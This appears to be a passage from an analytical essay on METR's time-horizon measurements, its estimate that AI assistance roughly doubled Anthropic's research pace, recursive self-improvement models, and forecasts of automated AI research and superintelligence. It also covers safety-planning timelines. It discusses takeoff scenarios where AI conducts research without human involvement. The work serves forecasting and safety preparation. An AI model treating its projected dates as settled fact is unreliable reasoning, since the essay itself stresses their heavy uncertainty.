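These results suggest that AI can't yet supply much of the missing feedback itself. According to iXBT, OpenAI's researchers also consider AI worse than themselves at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. But one of them was not at all sure that people would keep their advantage in choosing ideas for long.

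### Does missing feedback explain the gap?

OpenAI's success rates don't show agents at the company doing best at tasks with checkable results, as they should if models were weak mainly where programs can't score the work. The rates below come from OpenAI and from press reports on the same data. The last column is a rough classification that isn't part of the data.

| Kind of work | Success rate | Could a program check the result? |
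|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Partly |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Rarely |
| Communication | 69% | Rarely |
| Analysis | 58% | Partly |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | Mostly |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Mostly |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% | Partly |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% | Mostly |

Agents did better at answering questions and communicating than at writing code that a program could test. This pattern is hard to explain by a lack of automatic scoring alone, though the tasks may differ in length and difficulty, and the classifier that judged success may have been more lenient about written answers.

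Context is another plausible cause. METR distinguishes low-context tasks, which are self-contained, from high-context tasks, which require prior knowledge of a codebase. Someone writing code for OpenAI's own systems needs to know how those systems work and what will break if they change. A model trained mostly on self-contained tasks would get little practice at this, even if a program could easily test the code. It would then lack feedback on particular workplaces as much as on particular kinds of work.

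Companies may be able to collect some of that feedback from their own staff. OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5. Whenever a researcher accepts, corrects or discards the result, they are judging work on a real task with its full context. Those judgements could become training data, though the data would include any mistakes the researcher missed.

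### Do slopes differ by kind of work?

Progress varies even among tests with answers that are easy to check. Bengio and colleagues reported results for three benchmarks over roughly the first ten months of 2025. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%, a sixfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. The odds tripled on FrontierMath. The best score on GPQA Diamond, which has PhD-level science questions, rose from 75% to 85%, so the odds nearly doubled. Scores on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but a single slope doesn't describe them all.

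No comparable series exists for work that is hard to score. Rodriguez notes that METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed applies only to tasks that are easy to measure. Naam argues that automatic scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work. If he is right, a lack of feedback could slow progress first on work the benchmarks don't cover.

Such a slowdown could affect whole projects even if judgement is only a small part of them. Take projects in which 90% of the work is checkable and 10% requires judgement, and an agent that starts with a 40-hour horizon on both. Its checkable horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and its judgement horizon doubles every seven. Under the constant-error model, the error rates of the two parts add up in proportion to their share of the work:

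1/h = 0.9/h_checkable + 0.1/h_judgement

| Year | Growth of the checkable horizon | Growth of the whole-project horizon | Doubling time for whole projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10× | 8.3× | 3.9 months |
| 2 | 10× | 6.6× | 4.4 months |
| 3 | 10× | 4.9× | 5.2 months |
| 4 | 10× | 3.9× | 6.1 months |

At first, judgement hardly matters because it makes up only a tenth of the work. As agents make fewer mistakes on the rest, more of the remaining failures come from judgement, and growth approaches the slower rate. If agents start out weaker at judgement, as METR's tests suggest, the slowdown comes sooner. A chart based only on checkable tasks would not show the slowdown.

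## Is AI's own research work making the trend steeper?

AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, the company whose records outsiders have examined most closely. METR thinks that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that AI's help accounts for most of the speedup. But the estimate depends heavily on one company's index and on evidence that Anthropic won't publish, and the trend in public models hasn't steepened as much.

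### When the loop sustains itself

Better models can do more of the research that produces better models. As Rodriguez describes it, each new model then takes less time to develop than the last and does more of the research. Whether this leads to runaway growth depends on how much each gain in capability adds to the next model's gain.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that the acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities in each feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another, or roughly the number of times the first doubles when the second doubles once.

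The first of two links in a simple version of the loop runs from algorithms to research labour. Let s be the number of doublings in research labour produced by each doubling of algorithmic efficiency. If agents did all the research, and doubling efficiency only let a company run twice as many of them on the same chips, s would be 1. It is lower while people do much of the work, and it could exceed 1 if the agents also became more skilled.

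The other link runs from research labour back to algorithms. On the estimates for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues used, each doubling of labour eventually produces about 0.64 doublings of algorithmic efficiency if experimental compute stays the same. Multiplying the two links gives the strength of the loop:

G = 0.64 × s

If G is below 1, each trip around the loop adds less than the one before, and growth settles at a fixed multiple of what it would have been:

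growth of algorithms = growth without the loop / (1 − G)

If G is above 1, each trip adds more than the last, so growth keeps speeding up even with a fixed stock of chips. On these estimates, G is above 1 only if s exceeds about 1.6.

| Doublings of research labour per doubling of algorithmic efficiency (s) | Strength of the loop (G) | Growth of algorithms compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.2× |
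| 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.5× |
| 1 | 0.64 | 2.8× |
| 1.5 | 0.96 | about 25× |
| 2 | 1.28 | keeps speeding up |

A loop can therefore steepen the trend a good deal without sustaining itself. Close to the threshold, a small change in s changes growth enormously. Growth in horizons would speed up less than algorithmic progress, because horizons also depend on training compute, which the loop doesn't directly increase.

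Scarce experimental compute weakens the second link. The figure of 0.64 is based on a weight of two-thirds for labour in research. If experiments became the main constraint and labour's weight fell to one-third, s would have to exceed about 3.1 for the loop to sustain itself. The limit could also be stricter than any fixed weight implies. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for training runs, even infinitely fast researchers can only double its speed.

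The second link also weakens as ideas get harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort had risen across many industries while its productivity had fallen. Progress can still accelerate if the gains from more researchers working in parallel and reusing each other's results outweigh the extra effort that each improvement takes.

In September 2026, a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues from existing data suggested that the feedback loops weren't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger.

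### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free tokens. They also saw records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on agents, along with test scores for unreleased models.

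The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd thinks it probably uses an internal set of benchmarks larger than the 37 in Epoch's index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Three unreleased models contributed to the estimate. The Indian Express reports that they finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Before METR's study, Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae attributes the difference to the newer models in METR's data.

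METR's overall judgement also drew on the interviews and the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The staff disagreed, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and 80% of the increase comes from AI, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI's help would then be making its progress about 1.7 times as fast.

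METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Because it also found no clear bottleneck for the next 12 months, it sees a significant risk that progress will speed up further, though it says it may have missed something important.

The public can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's full report. Anthropic had also declined to share a few items with METR at all. METR could disclose only that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the argument, since METR found much of it ambiguous.

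Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up research.

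In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

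KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The gap between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported an acceleration of at least 1.5.

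These estimates aren't independent of one another, since they come from the same company's models and, at least partly, the same index. In November, McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

### Could the index exaggerate the speed-up?

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

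A slow baseline would inflate the ratio, and METR lists reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If the earlier rate had really been 36% higher than METR measured, the speed-up would shrink from 1.9 times to 1.4 times.

Catching up with rivals probably explains less. If the frontier advanced by one year while Anthropic made 1.9 years of progress just by catching up, Anthropic would have had to start about 11 months behind. In November 2025, its Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had measured. Rodriguez also says that Anthropic's three internal models are better than any the public has seen. Rivals may have strong unreleased models too, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have started nearly a year behind.

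A single large jump is harder to dismiss. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found that Anthropic seemed to have made at least half a year's normal progress in the two months before Claude Mythos Preview, and raised the question of whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Anthropic's trend line for its earlier models rose about 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, was only one point above the line.

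A jump of that size halfway through a year would make a line fitted to the whole year about one and a half times as steep as the old trend, even if growth before and after the jump hadn't changed. That ratio is at the bottom of METR's 95% interval. So one jump could account for much of the measured acceleration, but the three later models make it unlikely to explain all of it.

The index also covers only some kinds of work. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caveat that the speed-up might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model by separating narrow from broad capabilities. AI could get much better at AI research benchmarks without improving as much at other valuable work.

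The error could also go the other way. METR mentions evidence that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, and signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

### How productive would researchers have to be?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to the effect on individual researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted report. Her argument has three steps:

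1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If growth in training compute hasn't sped up, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.
2. Algorithmic progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute doesn't grow faster than before, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in progress, or four to nine times.
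3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

Cotra compares the tenfold increase to giving each researcher ten working days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because people on large teams spend time coordinating and get in each other's way.

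Plausible growth rates support the first step. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms used to improve 3.5-fold a year, for a total of about four doublings a year. To reach eight doublings a year without faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast as before.

The second step is more sensitive to its assumptions. If labour has a weight of two-thirds instead of one-half, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes only 2.8 to 5.2 times as much labour. If experiments matter more than labour, the labour needed rises well above Cotra's range.

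The third step matters most for the slope, because the slope stays steeper only if AI's contribution keeps growing. Suppose labour became ten times as productive and then stayed at that level. By the estimates behind the loop strength above, algorithms would eventually be about 4.3 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, adding about one doubling to the time horizon. Growth would then return to its old rate.

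In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 was half that. Cotra notes that 12 is close to her own estimate. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

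METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in its review of the company's February risk report. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, and it recommended a larger sample and more detailed response options. It also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

An earlier claim of a fourfold gain from Mythos met similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim to mean that AI is as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. It calls that very unlikely. People may report large gains on the tasks they give to AI and forget the work that it doesn't speed up. They may also use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done, which are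 worth less than the time they would have taken without it.

Output measures have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

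The estimated gain in output depends heavily on those assumptions. If code has a weight of one-third in a researcher's output, eight times as much code doubles that output. If half of the new code adds nothing useful, the effective increase is fourfold and output rises by about 60%. If code has a weight of one-half and all of the new code is useful, output nearly triples.

Estimates from outside Anthropic are lower. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, in which the median respondent said that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR thinks there are reasons to doubt even that. OpenAI's researchers said how much compute and staff they would give up to keep their coding agents, and their answers imply that the agents are worth about as much as having 1.3 to 1.7 times the labour.

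| Estimate | What it covers | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's researchers | Labour equivalent of the compute or staff they would give up | 1.3–1.7× |
| METR's survey of technical workers | Self-reported value of work | 1.4–2× |
| Anthropic's code output | Lines of code per engineer per day | 8× |
| Anthropic's staff using Mythos 5 | Self-reported productivity | about 6× |
| Anthropic's staff using its best internal model | Self-reported productivity | about 12× |
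| Cotra | Labour needed to explain METR's estimate | about 10× |

The low and high estimates imply very different effects on the trend. With Cotra's equal weights and the growth rates above, 1.7 times as much labour would speed up overall progress by only about 14%. That is close to the low end of Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for the year, which Zvi gives as a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times. AI can be the main reason for a doubling of progress at Anthropic only if Anthropic's researchers gain far more from AI than OpenAI's seem to. Otherwise, METR's estimate of the speed-up or AI's share of it is too high.

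Most of the benefit currently comes from AI assisting people. Anthropic's staff told METR that autonomous work by AI contributed less, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, the best agent made a training program only about 1.5% faster when it worked alone. Agents could still help people greatly by doing the programming while people choose which experiments to run.

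### AI or more resources?

METR's finding on compute is about the growth of training compute, so it doesn't rule out an increase in other research resources, such as chips for experiments and for running agents. Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that an increase in research compute accounts for much of the speed-up that others attribute to AI's help.

Under Greenblatt's formula for software progress, which Tadepalli uses, progress speeds up by 46% if AI doubles effective labour and by 37% if research compute doubles relative to its earlier trend. Together, the two changes double the rate of progress.

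In that case, neither cause alone accounts for the doubling, and there is no unique way to divide it between them. The company may buy more chips because of AI's help, and part of that help comes from spending more on chips to run agents.

The distinction still matters for forecasts. If the speed-up comes from faster growth in research compute, it will fade when that growth returns to normal, but it can continue for longer if each generation of models does more research with the same chips. METR thinks experimental compute is unlikely to hold Anthropic back in the next year, but this is a view about future limits and doesn't show how much of the past speed-up came from buying more compute.

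A loop that isn't self-sustaining could produce METR's central estimates. At the growth rates above, AI's 80% share would mean that algorithms improve about 2.2 times as fast as they would without AI. If growth had settled at that rate, the loop strength would be about 0.55, which is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' view that the loop is still below the threshold. But a loop that had recently passed the threshold could also have produced this speed-up so far, and one year of data isn't enough to tell whether growth is settling or still accelerating.

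### Why the public trend looks different

If horizons at Anthropic had been doubling every four months and their growth then sped up as much as AECI's did, they would now double about every two months. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, the horizon of Anthropic's best internal model would have reached about 200 hours in October 2026, compared with about 36 hours at the earlier rate.

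GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is much closer to the lower figure, and the doubling time in METR's November update, 3.6 months, is also well above two months. But that update covers only public models, so it leaves out the unreleased ones that raised METR's estimate for Anthropic. A speed-up that began inside Anthropic would show up in the public data only when it released those models. A point on AECI may also not correspond to the same change in horizon as a point on Epoch's index.

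OpenAI's internal data don't show a similar speed-up either. On the company's own research tasks, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October 2026, although its researchers were using agents much more by the end. Even if a changing mix of tasks hides some of the improvement, the data are a reason not to assume every leading developer has sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has.

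Records of discoveries could provide a check that doesn't depend on any company's benchmarks. METR's *Notes* describe an August 2026 analysis in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had increased the rate of discovery. These records have their own biases, because people may find more by searching more, and the easiest discoveries may come first. Advances in algorithms are the most relevant to whether AI is speeding up its own progress, but AI companies keep many of theirs secret.

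## How would a steeper or flatter slope change forecasts and safety planning?

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI agents will succeed half the time at month-long tasks by mid-2027 and at year-long tasks by mid-2028. A return to the old seven-month doubling time would delay the first milestone by about seven months and the second by more than a year and a half. A steeper slope also means developers and governments have to start preparing for a given capability earlier, while AI agents are still well short of it.

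### Dates from a 40-hour horizon

The time left until a milestone is the doubling time D multiplied by the number of doublings still to come:

months to go = D × log₂(target / current horizon)

Press reports around METR's November 2026 update put the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 40 hours, a working week. Reaching a work-month of 167 hours would take 2.1 more doublings, and reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours would take 5.6.

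| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7 months (mid-2027) | 20 months (mid-2028) |
| 7 months | 14 months (early 2028) | 40 months (early 2030) |
| 12 months | 25 months (late 2028) | 68 months (mid-2032) |

These dates count from November. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September would make each date two months earlier. "A working week" is also approximate. If the true figure is 30 hours, the dates in the top row would be about six weeks later, and if it is 50 hours, they would be about five weeks earlier.

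An error in the starting horizon shifts every forecast date by the same amount, but the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the number of doublings left. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 on TH1.1 is 107 to 161 days. Across that range, month-long tasks are 7 to 11 months away and year-long tasks are 20 to 30 months away.

For milestones that are close, uncertainty about the starting horizon can affect a forecast more than uncertainty about the slope. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current pace. TH2's longer tasks have probably narrowed such intervals. But for forecasts of when AI will complete month-long tasks, how well METR can measure today's models still matters at least as much as the slope.

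Requiring 80% success pushes the dates back further. The 80% horizon is now eight hours if it is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it was on average in METR's original data, or about 3.6 hours if it is an eleventh, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Doubling time | Year-long tasks at 50% | At 80%, starting from 8 hours | At 80%, starting from 3.6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 20 months | 29 months | 33 months |
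| 7 months | 40 months | 56 months | 64 months |
| 12 months | 68 months | 96 months | 109 months |

The stricter standard adds 8 to 12 months at the current slope and about twice that at the old slope. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post by a METR staff member, found the same pattern with smaller delays of a few months on the recent trend and about a year on the long-run trend.

Forecasts based on real research tasks are later still. OpenAI's published success rates imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours in October 2026, doubling about every five months. At that pace, agents would reach month-long tasks in mid-2029 and year-long tasks in late 2030, about two years or more later than the dates from METR's chart. Most of that gap comes from the lower starting point.

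### If each doubling gets easier or harder

So far the doubling time has stayed fixed. If each doubling instead takes r times as long as the one before, N doublings take

months to go = D × (1 − r^N) / (1 − r)

Starting again from a first doubling of 3.6 months, the dates become:

| Each doubling takes | Month-long tasks at 50% | Year-long tasks at 50% | Year-long tasks at 80%, from 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
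| 10% less time than the last | 7 months | 16 months | 20 months |
| The same time | 7 months | 20 months | 29 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 8 months | 26 months | 41 months |

The assumption about doubling times hardly changes the forecast date for month-long tasks, but it moves the date for year-long tasks at 80% success by almost two years. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, time horizons would exceed any finite length by November 2029, or by May 2028 if each took 20% less.

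New measurements won't soon show which of the three assumptions is right. After a year, the assumptions give horizons of about 580, 400 and 320 hours. The highest and lowest are each within about half a doubling of the middle one, which is roughly how far individual models fall from the trend line. A forecaster therefore has to choose r mostly from theory, and for distant milestones that choice can matter as much as the measured slope.

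Nguyen and Fithian offer some evidence for assuming a constant doubling time. In their re-analysis, tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling beyond 30 minutes adds about the same difficulty. Horizons also kept growing as quickly after they passed 30 minutes, doubling about every 3.6 months from o1's 40 minutes in December 2024 to GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September 2026. But the longest tasks in Nguyen and Fithian's data take about 30 hours, so their result doesn't cover the next doublings.

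### The AI Futures model

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, is the best-known attempt to combine these effects. It starts from METR's trend and a guess at the horizon needed for an Automated Coder, the group's term for an AI system that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff.

The model then adjusts the trend because growth in compute, labour and data may slow, AI may speed up research, and later doublings may be easier or harder than earlier ones. Users can set the difficulty of later doublings, though the group prefers a superexponential curve. The model also converts the required horizon into effective compute, so its forecast dates depend on how fast compute and algorithms improve.

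An Automated Coder still needs people to decide what to research. In the model's next stage, AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. When its taste matches that of the best human researcher, it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher and can do all AI research without people. The pace of progress then depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In some simulations, superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, follows within months. In others, progress stalls until developers add more compute.

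Some of the model's settings come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses that strongly affect the forecast. The group's earlier model predicted full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028, while the December 2025 version predicted 2032. The date changed mainly because the group became less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. New data had a smaller effect.

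Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, also adjusted the result by hand. He moved the median the model gave with his settings from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for model errors and data shortages. He gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. His distribution extends that late because it includes scenarios in which the trend stalls.

By November 2026 the project had reversed direction. After METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi disagrees with the project and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, which implies that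 the project puts it at 50% or more.

The public horizon trend can explain little of this revision, because its slope was about the same in November as in January. At a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would be about 530 hours, or three work-months, at the end of 2027. If the doubling time halved immediately, the horizon would be about 7,000 hours, or three and a half work-years. So someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 must think either that the slope will soon steepen a lot or that a horizon of a few work-months is enough.

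Other forecasters moved the same way. Rodriguez reports that Ryan Greenblatt called METR's findings a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Zvi thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a serious possibility but worries that some people now treat it as the baseline. Mother Jones reports that even in the AI safety community, most people expect extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months.

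Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, cite a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The survey a year earlier had given 2060. Rewording the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

Disagreement about the recent slope can't explain a forecast like 2047. For AI to first handle year-long tasks then, its time horizon would have to double only about every three and a half years from now on. To expect 2047 despite the trend, someone would have to think that the trend will slow that much, or that AI could have a work-year horizon and still be unable to do much human work. Many of the researchers surveyed may not have considered the trend, since they answered in 2023, before METR published it.

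### How earlier forecasts have done

METR's original six-year trend, in which time horizons doubled every seven months, was too slow. Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Doubling that every seven months gives about six and a half hours in September 2026, a sixth of GPT-6 Astra's horizon. Kwa and colleagues also tentatively estimated a doubling time of three to five months from six recent models. That gives 14 to 79 hours for the same month, so it predicted 2026 better than the six-year trend.

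*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projected that AI would be able to do month-long tasks by the end of 2027 if time horizons doubled every four months, or by the end of 2029 if they doubled every seven. On the current trend, this would happen about six months before the earlier date. The post also gave a median forecast of the end of 2028 for the automation of AI research, and that forecast has not yet been resolved.

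*I underestimated AI capabilities again* is Ajeya Cotra's back-test of her own forecast. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached the time horizon that she had given a one-in-five chance of being exceeded by the end of the year. Her median of 24 hours implied that the horizon would double about every six months, but from Claude Opus 4.5 to Astra its doubling time was a little over three months. One result near the edge of a forecaster's range isn't strong evidence of bad calibration, but METR's 2025 trend was also too slow.

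*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, by forecasting progress that was too fast. A commenter in tdo's forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the scenario's superexponential curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes that August. He took this as strong evidence against the curve. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.5 ended the year at 27 minutes, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in the spring of 2026, only a few months later than the curve had forecast.

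The gap has since widened again. According to Naam, the scenario had AI completing tasks that take months by late 2026. If the best public models now have an 80% horizon of eight hours, they need more than four doublings to reach even one work-month, which would take about 16 months at the current pace. But the scenario's forecast for AI research was too slow. Rodriguez points out that in the scenario, AI research reaches the pace METR found at Anthropic only in early 2027.

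These results suggest that the recent exponential trend has given more accurate one- to two-year forecasts than either the long-run trend or a strongly superexponential curve. But all the results depend on one organisation's task suites, and the latest also depend on the rounded 40-hour figure.

### Why a long horizon is not automated work

If AI agents reached a 50% horizon of one work-year, companies would still need people to check the agents' work, because about half of their attempts at year-long tasks would fail. Even for a 40-hour task, a person might spend eight hours checking the result, then have to redo the whole task if the agent failed.

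| Agent's success rate | Time to check | Average human time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 28 hours | 30% |
| 50% | 20 hours | 40 hours | none |
| 80% | 8 hours | 16 hours | 60% |
| 95% | 8 hours | 10 hours | 75% |

Better checking can save as much time as several months of progress on the horizon trend. In practice, people can often save even more time by repairing a failed attempt instead of starting again, but a checker may also miss an error.

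Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, describe a case in which checking a coding agent's work required an expert. The physicist supervising the agent found an invalid physical calculation in software that had passed its numerical tests. That software would have counted as a success on an automatically scored benchmark.

Malo and colleagues also looked for signs that companies were replacing purchased software with tools built by agents. Horizons had doubled about every 129 days since 2023, and people were creating much more software. Yet purchased software's share of US investment had grown. In a separate survey of organisations, 32% of respondents said they had skipped at least one software purchase because they could build what they needed. Malo and colleagues expect capability to advance before the market visibly changes, and they call their projections an extrapolation,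 not a forecast of customer behaviour.

Surveys show that AI researchers expect this lag to be long. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after the date for machines that can do every task better than humans. The wording of the questions probably explains part of that difference, but full automation also requires companies to adopt the machines.

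For some dangers, a 50% horizon is closer to the right measure. An agent that breaks into a computer network on half its attempts is dangerous because an attacker can try again. Security planning should use the earlier dates from 50% horizons, while forecasts of jobs and productivity should use horizons at higher success rates and allow time for adoption.

### Starting earlier and testing more often

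The time between a warning and a danger also depends on the slope. If planners act when the horizon reaches some warning level, they have

warning time = D × log₂(danger level / warning level)

Suppose a company needs 12 months to install protections before agents can do month-long tasks. If agents' time horizon doubles every seven months, the company can wait to start until the horizon is about 51 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the company has to start at about 17 hours, which public models had already passed by the time GPT-6 Astra came out. If it waited until 51 hours, it would have only about six months.

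A steeper slope also makes test results go out of date faster. The table shows how much the horizon grows between tests. The last column uses a doubling time of two months, which Anthropic's internal models would have if their horizons had sped up as much as the company's index.

| Time between tests | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
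| 3 months | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.8× |
| 6 months | 1.8× | 3.2× | 8× |
| 12 months | 3.3× | 10× | 64× |

A developer has to test at least once per doubling time to keep the growth between tests below twofold. Publication also takes time. METR published its update 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, long enough for the trend to rise by about 60%.

Bengio and colleagues concluded in October 2025 that a yearly safety report could no longer keep up and began publishing updates between editions. Sarma and colleagues also think annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. They recommend watching several indicators continuously, including time horizons, scores on private benchmarks and researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them.

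With a steeper slope, task suites also become too easy for the best models sooner. When METR released TH1.1 in January 2026, the best model's time horizon was 1.6 doublings below 16 hours, the limit of the suite's reliable estimates. Closing that gap would have taken 11 months at the old slope but less than six at the current one. It took a few months at most, since Cotra was already calling the suite nearly saturated by early March.

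If TH2 gave reliable estimates up to one work-month, it would last about seven months from November 2026. Extending it to a work-year would add another 13 months, but METR would have to write and time tasks 12 times as long. Longer tasks improve the measurements. METR reported that the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the best estimate on TH1 and only 2.3 times on TH1.1. But at the current slope, doubling the length of a suite's longest tasks makes the suite last only 3.6 months longer.

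Planners can partly make up for a steeper slope by working faster. If the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6, a safety team has to do 94% more work per month to get the same amount done per doubling. OpenAI says that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, which would cover most of that increase. But some work, such as building a secure data centre or watching how a model behaves over several months, takes about the same time with twice the staff.

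Because the dates are so uncertain, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several scenarios and decide in advance what evidence would make them change plans. One trigger they suggest is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. On METR's scale, which here means 50% success on benchmark tasks, agents are one doubling away from two working weeks. They would reach that length in March 2027 at the current slope or June 2027 at the old one. Another suggested trigger is AI largely automating more than half of AI research. According to Rodriguez, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work by August 2026, under human supervision.

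Some plans don't have to follow the slope this closely. Sarma and colleagues think governments can adjust workforce policy as they observe changes in jobs and productivity. But safety and security measures need to respond to capabilities, because acting only after harm is visible could be too late.

### Anthropic's threshold of two years' progress in one

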